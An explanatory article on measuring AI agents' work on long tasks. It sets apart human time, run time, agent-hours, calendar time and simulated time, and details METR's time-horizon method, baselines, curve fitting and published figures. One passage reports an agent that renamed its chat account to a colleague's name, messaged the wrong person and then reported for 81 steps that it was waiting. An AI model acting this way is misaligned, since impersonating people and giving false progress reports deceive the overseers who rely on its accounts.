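# Human time and agent run time in measuring what AI agents can do on long tasks

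## The different clocks for an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, and reading the results before it continues. Developers, researchers and journalists often describe agents by the length of the work they can do, with figures ranging from minutes to months. Some of these figures measure how long a skilled person would need for the task, while others measure how long the agent's program ran or how many days passed inside a simulation. An agent can finish in half an hour what takes a person half a day, and it can also run all night and produce nothing, so a figure in hours means little unless the reader knows which kind of time it measures.

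*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The model receives the user's request as tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software around the model carries out the action, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

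The software that runs this loop is the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. This matters for timing because the hours measured for a model may change when it runs in a different harness.

### Five clocks

**Human time** is the working time that a skilled person needs for a task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, bases its well-known measure on human time, which it gets mostly by paying professionals to do the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use "skilled" to mean that the person knows the field but has no prior knowledge of the particular task. A two-hour task therefore takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, but might take the person who wrote the code much less.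 Human time is a property of the task, so it stays the same whichever agent attempts it.

METR restricts what counts as one task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

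**Run time** is the clock time from the start to the end of an agent's run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their own time, measures it from when the agent receives the task to when the session ends. The agent can look at a clock, but it cannot alter the record because the timer is outside the sealed environment in which it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead times single turns of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted. A session of many short turns can therefore be long by *AgentTime*'s measure and short by Anthropic's.

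An agent can keep running without doing useful work. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 steps that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and accomplished nothing. Even when an agent is working, it can take a long time because each step is slow. As *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out, run time combines the number of steps with the time each step takes. Sixty steps take half an hour at 30 seconds each, but two hours at two minutes each.

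**Agent-hours** are run time summed over all the agents at work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) add up the run time of all the turns each user starts in a day, including turns that overlap, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours. For OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to roughly three agents running day and night. The total includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses but leaves out longer ones, most of which they attribute to agents that are paused or waiting for the user. Agent-hours are relevant to how much agent activity someone has to pay for and monitor.

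**Calendar time** is all the time from the start of a project to its end, including nights, queues and reviews. A customer who asks "when will it be ready?" is asking about calendar time. METR reports that evaluating a new model takes about 1,000 agent runs, which should in theory finish in about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

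**Simulated time** passes only inside an artificial environment. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine business, and each tool use advances the simulated clock by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours. The model that lasted longest reached day 222, while a person at the same controls covered 67 simulated days in five hours. Each run stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that mostly skipped ahead to the next morning would reach a later date than one that did more each day. Other designs fix the span in advance. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days and decides when each day ends. Simulated time indicates how long a sequence of events an agent had to manage coherently, but it does not convert to real hours at a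 fixed rate.

### One task on every clock

Suppose a small shop's program for reordering stock orders too late before holidays. The job is to fix the program and test the fix in a simulator that runs through 90 days of sales in a minute. A skilled programmer who has never seen the code needs four working hours. She gets the job on Monday at 16:00, works for an hour, and goes home. On Tuesday she works three more hours and delivers a correct fix at noon.

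The shop owner could also give the job to agents on Monday at 16:00 and look at the result on Tuesday at 10:00. Three such attempts might go as follows. A quick agent finds and repairs the fault, runs the simulator once and stops at 16:30. A persistent agent misreads the fault, patches the wrong part of the program and keeps trying until midnight. It runs the simulator 40 times and hands over a program that still orders late. Ten agents share the job, work for an hour, run the simulator five times and repair the fault.

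| Attempt | Human time of the task | Run time | Agent-hours | Calendar time | Simulated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 4 hours | – | – | 20 hours | 90 days | solved |
| Quick agent | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 18 hours | 90 days | solved |
| Persistent agent | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 | 18 hours | 3,600 days | failed |
| Team of ten agents | 4 hours | 1 hour | 10 | 18 hours | 450 days | solved |

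The persistent agent made the longest run, and it was the only attempt that failed. It would be true but misleading to report only that the agent worked on its own for eight hours and took a shop through almost ten years of trading. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, and they note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. In such cases, some of the run time comes from mistakes.

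The team made the same repair as the quick agent but used twenty times the agent-hours and took twice as long, because its agents had to divide a job whose parts depend on each other and then fit the pieces back into one program. Calendar time is the same for all three attempts by agents because the owner was asleep, so a faster model would not have brought the repair forward. Human time is four hours for every attempt. We can say that the quick agent did four hours of human work in half an hour, eight times as fast as the programmer. There is no such ratio for the persistent agent, because it never delivered the repair.

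### Working hours and hours on the clock

Human time counts only working hours, so a day or month of human time is shorter than a calendar day or month. A working day is about 8 hours and a working week about 40. Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 hours, or about 21 working days, because people cannot work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours, more than four times as many.

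Most mistakes come from treating human time and run time as interchangeable. A task with a human time of 24 hours is three days' work for a person, but a 24-hour run can't be converted into "three days of human work" by dividing by eight. In those 24 hours, the agent may have done work that would take a person two weeks, or only an hour, or it may have been waiting for Alex Turner. Similarly, a "one-month task" in METR's sense takes a person 167 working hours, while 167 hours of continuous running is just under a week.

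### What a time horizon is not

People most often confuse human time with agent run time when they read METR's headline figure, the time horizon, which is given in hours. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that, on METR's kind of task, the agent should succeed about half the time when the task would take a skilled person four hours. The agent's own runs on such tasks might last ten minutes or ten hours, and the horizon would be the same.

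The first question in METR's list of frequently asked questions is whether the time horizon is the length of time that current agents can act autonomously. METR answers that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an AI spends on it. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary so much with the agent's set-up and with the provider whose computers run the model. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, put the same correction at the top of a list of misreadings that METR published in January 2026. He describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that the hours of work have to follow one another, which is not the case for a thousand small jobs.

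Anthropic gives a similar warning when it presents its own timings of Claude Code alongside METR's figure, and it declines to infer one from the other. The field's vocabulary can still cause confusion. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes research on "long-horizon agents" as the study of sustaining execution over many steps, which sounds like run time, and then cites METR's time horizon as a way to quantify that ability. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a longer horizon means a longer run.

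### Why the clock matters for delegation and risk

Whether to hand a job to an agent depends first on how much human time it would save and how likely the agent is to succeed. Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not make every shorter task safe to delegate, because some are worth delegating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially when mistakes have serious consequences and checking is hard. Run time matters afterwards, when the owner needs to decide when to check on the agent. It is a poor basis for choosing an agent, because an agent can run for a long time and still fail. Agent-hours count toward the bill, and calendar time determines what delivery date to promise the customer.

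Confusing human time with agent run time can do more harm when the subject is risk. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month as the target of their forecasts because they thought AI at that level might produce large economic value or take catastrophic actions. They drew on the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the task would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also observed that new employees become useful after about a month, once they have absorbed the context of their job. Both reasons concern what a person can get done in 167 working hours, so an agent would not have to run for a month to reach the target. If it finished the same project in two days, people would have less time to step in.

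A long run carries its own risks, because an agent that overruns can exhaust a computing budget, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note, and a false assumption has more chances to spread from memory into action. But if the shop owner inspected every run after four hours, the persistent agent, which gets nowhere, would be inspected, while the quick agent would have changed the program and stopped long before then. In the run with the renamed chat account, the agent made only two changes outside itself, the new name and the misdirected message, and it made both before the waiting began.

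## How the human time of a task is measured

One programmer took four hours to repair the shop's reordering program, so the task's human time was four hours. Someone else with the same training might have taken two hours or eight, or might have given up. To rate the tasks behind METR's time horizon, Kwa and colleagues had several people attempt most of them and combined the recorded times for each task into one figure. A person who makes these timed attempts is called a baseliner, and each attempt is a baseline. Their paper uses more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

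### The three task sets

The paper's 170 tasks come from three collections. The shortest tasks are the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files, including "credentials.txt", is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail at almost all longer tasks.

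HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, one of its tasks, takes a person about 9 minutes. Another task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another when only example files show the rules, takes 56 minutes. RE-Bench consists of research problems in machine learning, such as making a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

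| Task set | Tasks in the paper | Human time | Baseliners | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | a web app that times each answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | outside professionals | successful attempts, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | outside professionals | the time limit |

The paper uses only part of HCAST. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of the same tasks, reports that the full collection has 189 tasks and that 140 baseliners made 563 attempts at them. METR has since expanded its own suite to about 230 tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

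### Timing a person

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These baseliners get the same instructions as an agent, work in the same computing environment and try to reach a target score as quickly as possible. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it discards attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. It pays for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

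The measured time also includes the time a baseliner spends getting oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain only a few minutes of work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Time spent on instructions could help explain this result, because it lengthens a short task for a person without necessarily making it harder for a model.

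The usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much to time SWAA tasks accurately. METR's employees therefore answered in a purpose-built web app that timed them from the end of the general instructions until they chose an answer. They did each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times. METR dropped five of its 71 draft tasks because more than one person had failed them.

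On RE-Bench, every baseliner has eight hours and tries to get the best possible score. METR gives all seven tasks a human time of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

### Turning several times into one

If several people succeed at an HCAST task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. This means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root:

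$$t_{\text{task}} = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \dots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose three baseliners repair the shop's program in 2, 4 and 8 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of these times, which gives a human time of 4 hours. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 4 hours and 40 minutes. In the geometric mean, someone who takes twice as long as the middle person cancels out someone who takes half as long. The geometric mean is also less affected by one very slow attempt. If the slowest baseliner had needed 16 hours, the arithmetic mean would have risen to 7 hours and 20 minutes, but the geometric mean only to about 5 hours.

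Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts the success of AI models better and because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. According to METR, using arithmetic means would make its task time estimates about 25% longer. An employer estimating the total bill for a hundred such repairs would still need the arithmetic mean, since slow attempts cost money too.

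### What counts as one task

An HCAST task consists of instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR also requires that people can't trivially split the work into independent pieces. This rules out treating a thousand one-hour maths problems as a single long task. It also rules out searching for a few facts in a text of ten million words, because many readers could each take a part.

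Kwa and colleagues had to apply this rule when they took five issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's internal code repositories. One issue described two unrelated jobs, which took a maintainer (one of the people who look after the code) 235 minutes and 5 minutes. As a single task, the issue would have had a human time of four hours. The researchers split it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then completed the 5-minute job in all five of its runs and the 235-minute job in none.

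### Low context and the "two-hour task"

Human time also depends on what the person already knows about the project. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. Someone who maintains a program may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs and know which file to open and whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's baseliners have little of this context, so they have to work such things out or do without them.

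The researchers used the five internal issues to see how much this matters. They asked contractors from the baseliner pool to resolve issues that maintainers had already resolved in their normal work. A maintainer then scored each solution from 0 to 1, where 1 means it could go into the code unchanged and 0.25 means it needed minor changes first.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
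|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second job | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques used in the code, and had to find out, for example, what a program called DVC was. The AI agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, yet no agent completed it in about 30 runs. That would be surprising for a five-minute task, but much less so for one that takes an hour and a half. The researchers concluded that the contractors' times matched the agents' results better than the maintainers' times did. They had only four pairs of times, all from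 one repository, so it is more certain that contractors are slower than how much slower they are.

A "two-hour task" is therefore ambiguous unless we know who would take two hours to do it. At the ratios in this experiment, a contractor's two-hour task would take a maintainer between about 7 and 24 minutes, while a maintainer's two-hour task could take a contractor between 10 and 36 hours. A manager who reads that an agent has a two-hour time horizon might give it work that takes her own experienced engineers two hours, but that work could be far longer on METR's scale.

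The gap should be smaller for most of METR's tasks, because METR designed them, unlike the internal issues, to need little context. METR still says its figures probably overestimate how long experts take, since professionals know more about the tasks in their daily work. But Kwa and colleagues think their expert baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, so an average engineer without context might need longer than the rated time.

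### Attempts that fail

Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners succeeded 286 times on the longer tasks, out of 558 attempts by one count and about 460 by another, so between 38% and 49% of attempts failed. Failed attempts do not affect a task's human time. If a fourth programmer worked on the shop's program for eight hours and gave up, the task's human time would still be four hours.

The researchers give two reasons for this. To use the failures properly, they would need to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent on it, which would take far more baselines than they could collect. They also thought that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to AI models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay encouraged this, because a contractor could expect to earn more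 by guessing quickly or stopping early and moving on to an easier task.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to be left out. The effect is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues are less confident in the time ratings for these tasks and suspect that the ratings are too low. If so, they are also underestimating what the models can do.

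METR could instead use survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for cases where researchers know only that something lasted at least a certain time. The fourth programmer's attempt would then count as evidence that the repair takes him more than eight hours. If we count his time as exactly eight hours, the geometric mean of the four times is about 4 hours and 45 minutes, and his real time would raise it. However, the standard method assumes that the people who stop are otherwise like those who continue. If he stopped because he lacked the expertise, he might never have finished, and his attempt would lengthen the rating for a reason that has little to do with AI.

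*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler from 29 November 2026, estimates that taking the failures into account raises the time horizons of AI models by 28% to 47%. A four-hour horizon would become about 5 to 6 hours.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves, in the same way as for an AI model. Since METR paid for up to eight hours per task, they expected about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, and they warn that it is not directly comparable with the figures for models. They therefore reject the conclusion that OpenAI's o3 model had overtaken the professionals in 2025, although the same paper gives o3 a longer horizon of about 110 minutes.

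Others have nevertheless used the baseliners' success rates as a standard for AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than METR's baseliners. Measured this way, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This horizon depends heavily on how hard the baseliners tried. A comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* cites a calculation in which people with better incentives do about twice as well on the longest tasks, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes by this definition.

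### Tasks that nobody has timed

The human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks in the paper are estimates. METR's researchers based them on similar tasks with baselines and on test runs under looser conditions. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no baselines, and the eight-hour limit on pay is one likely reason. Estimates are becoming more important. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

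Kwa and colleagues checked how far human estimates can be off on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Its annotators had put each issue into one of four time bands. The researchers represented each band by a single value, which was 3.9 minutes for issues under 15 minutes and two hours for issues of one to four hours. They then had baseliners do six of the issues:

- Four issues from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the estimate.
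- Two issues from the band of one to four hours took an average of 131.6 minutes, about 10% more than the estimate.

The annotators imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so their low estimates don't necessarily mean they were bad at guessing. This kind of error does more damage than one that affects all tasks equally, because it shortens the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones nearly unchanged. Weak models then look worse than they should next to strong ones, and progress looks faster. On SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

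A cheaper option is to ask an AI model for an estimate. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a task's description, along with reference points for easy and hard tasks, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. Like an annotator, a model that only reads the description can miss a difficulty that appears once work starts.

BRIDGE itself works out human time from which AI models succeed at a task. It gives each task a difficulty *b* and each model an ability *θ*, and it takes the chance of success to be

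$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *a* describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues estimated all these values from the results of many models on several benchmarks. They then took METR's tasks, whose human times they had, and fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. They can use this line to estimate a human time for a new task from the models' results, without hiring anyone.

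The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Errors on single tasks can still be large because the times cover such a wide range. If the times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, the typical error would be about a factor of three. Liu and colleagues also report that their predictions agree well with the time bands of SWE-bench Verified, but on the easiest issues those bands differ greatly from the baseliners' times.

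BRIDGE offers little help with the longest tasks, where human baselines are scarcest. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they left out every challenge that no model had solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty. The method also assumes that whatever makes a task longer for people makes it harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found an exception in a task that involves looking up a fact in a folder of documents. When they replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave less guidance about which document to search, the baseliners' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, failed to find them because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Based on o1's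 results alone, the version that took people longer would have looked like the shorter task.

### Whether the baseliners are a fair sample

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Small size and bias cause different problems, and the small size is a minor problem for the horizons. The longer tasks with baselines have only three or four successful attempts each, so the rating of any one task could easily be wrong by chance, but such errors partly cancel out across many tasks. METR says that adding random noise to the baseline times barely changed its results, and ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

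Bias is more serious, because hiring more people of the same kind would not remove it. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It defends its choices as reasonable and says that consistency mattered most. ErnestScribbler allows for a larger error. If the baseliners as a group differed from the people we have in mind by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A four-hour horizon could then really be anything from 1 hour and 44 minutes to more than 9 hours.

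METR's appeal to consistency works better for the trend than for the horizons themselves. If all human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Defenders of METR also point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replies in a comment at Transformer that many of those benchmarks use annotators' guesses for human time, so their errors may be similar.

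The doubling time could still be wrong if the error changes with the length of the task. METR argues that such an error would have little effect on the long-run trend, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. It is less sure about recent years. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

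ErnestScribbler raises a related concern that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Strong baseliners finish sooner, so the hard tasks would have time ratings that are too short compared with the easy ones, and the newest models would have made more progress than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

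## From human times to a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR runs an agent on the tasks and records which ones it succeeds at. The agent gets most short tasks right and most long ones wrong, with mixed results in between. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first announced the method, reported that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR therefore fits a curve that gives the chance of success for any human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to 50%.

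### The success curve

The curve has two adjustable numbers:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the human time of a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t/h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the steepness. A larger *b* makes the chance of success fall faster as tasks get longer.

If an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a steepness of 1.15, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task. That task is a quarter of the horizon, and 0.25 to the power 1.15 is about 0.20, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.20). An 8-hour task is four times the horizon, and 4 to the power 1.15 is about 4.9, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 4.9), or 17%.

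| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 83% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 17% |

This agent would have a 31% chance of completing the four-hour repair of the shop's program. It can sometimes complete tasks four times as long as its horizon, so the horizon is not the longest task it can do. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, first describes the measure as based on the longest task a model can complete, then gives the correct method.

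The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. To see this, take the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. They come to (*h/t*)^*b*, so their logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b\ln h - b\ln t$$

The log-odds of success form a straight line when plotted against ln *t*, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, here about 0.45. Going from one minute to two reduces the odds by the same proportion as going from four hours to eight. The curve assumes this, and the data don't support it everywhere.

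For each run, the fit uses the human time of the task and whether the agent succeeded, but not the agent's run time. If a provider served the same model twice as fast, the model's time horizon would stay the same, unless the extra speed let it finish runs that a time limit would otherwise have cut off.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate *q*:

$$h_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/b}$$

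For the agent above, the 80% horizon is about 36 minutes, less than a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be just over two minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, since an agent can fail only one task in a hundred at that level.

Real models can have flatter curves than this example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a steepness of about 0.8. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a steepness of about 0.6. Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% but only two more minutes at 80%. If these figures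 are right, someone who needed half-hour jobs done reliably would have gained almost nothing from the newer model.

The differences in steepness between models may not be real. METR fits a separate steepness for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that giving all models the same steepness predicted their results better on 11 of 12 measures. They tested this by cross-validation, fitting the curves to some of the tasks and predicting the results on the rest. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so some of the apparent difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is probably noise. METR also finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

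### Runs, weights and intervals

Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then makes six independent runs of each task in a larger test set. In the original suite, it made about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI.

METR learns less from six runs of one task than from single runs of six different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent given the fitted curves, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. Running a task again usually gives the same result, so the precision of a horizon depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of runs.

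The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and tasks in the same family may differ only in detail. An agent that has the right method for one may well solve them all, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family of one. If all tasks had equal weight, it would count nine times as much.

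METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by bootstrapping. It builds a new set of results by sampling at random from the real ones, first choosing task families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task. Some tasks appear several times in the new set and others not at all. METR fits the curve to this set, records the horizon, and repeats the process thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons.

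### What succeeding half the time means

According to METR, a 50% chance of success reflects both differences between tasks and variation between runs of the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This split makes retrying after a failure less useful. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success. If we instead treat a third of the tasks as ones GPT-5 always solves, a third as ones it never solves, and a third as ones it solves half the time, the chance is only 58%. After one failure, the next attempt has about a 17% chance of success, because the task is now more likely to be one that GPT-5 never solves. The shop owner would do better to find out which kinds of repair an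 agent can do than to have it retry a repair it has failed.

### Running out of long tasks

To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. With a steepness of 1.15, an agent still solves 31% of tasks at twice its horizon and 17% at four times its horizon. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, tasks at four times the horizon would be 64 hours long, but the longest tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn of 2026 take about 30 hours.

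*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task because some bootstrap samples leave out most of the long tasks that the model fails. The curve fitted to such a sample declines so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond the available data.

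A difference of only a few solved tasks can separate very different horizons here. Suppose there are ten 8-hour tasks. With a steepness of 1.15, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve about six of them and one with a 24-hour horizon about eight, so by this rough calculation, solving two more tasks would double the estimated horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

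Becker's 14 and a half hours is METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 dropped to 12 hours. The strongest models were the most affected, probably because such a penalty tends to flatten the curve, and when a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

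Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do it.

### METR's published horizons

METR has revised its suite twice. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used to calculate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models. In January 2026 METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with more long tasks and new software for running them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 157 HCAST tasks, 5 from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA in TH1.1.

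METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. Even so, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite to about 3 hours on the new one, although the model had not changed. Comparisons between models are therefore safest when both figures come from the same version of the suite.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Source |
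|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |

The last row is only a lower bound. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. At that point METR had not published horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

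The doubling time measures how fast horizons grow. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The first and last rows of the table give a rough estimate. The horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings. The two releases were 35 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months.

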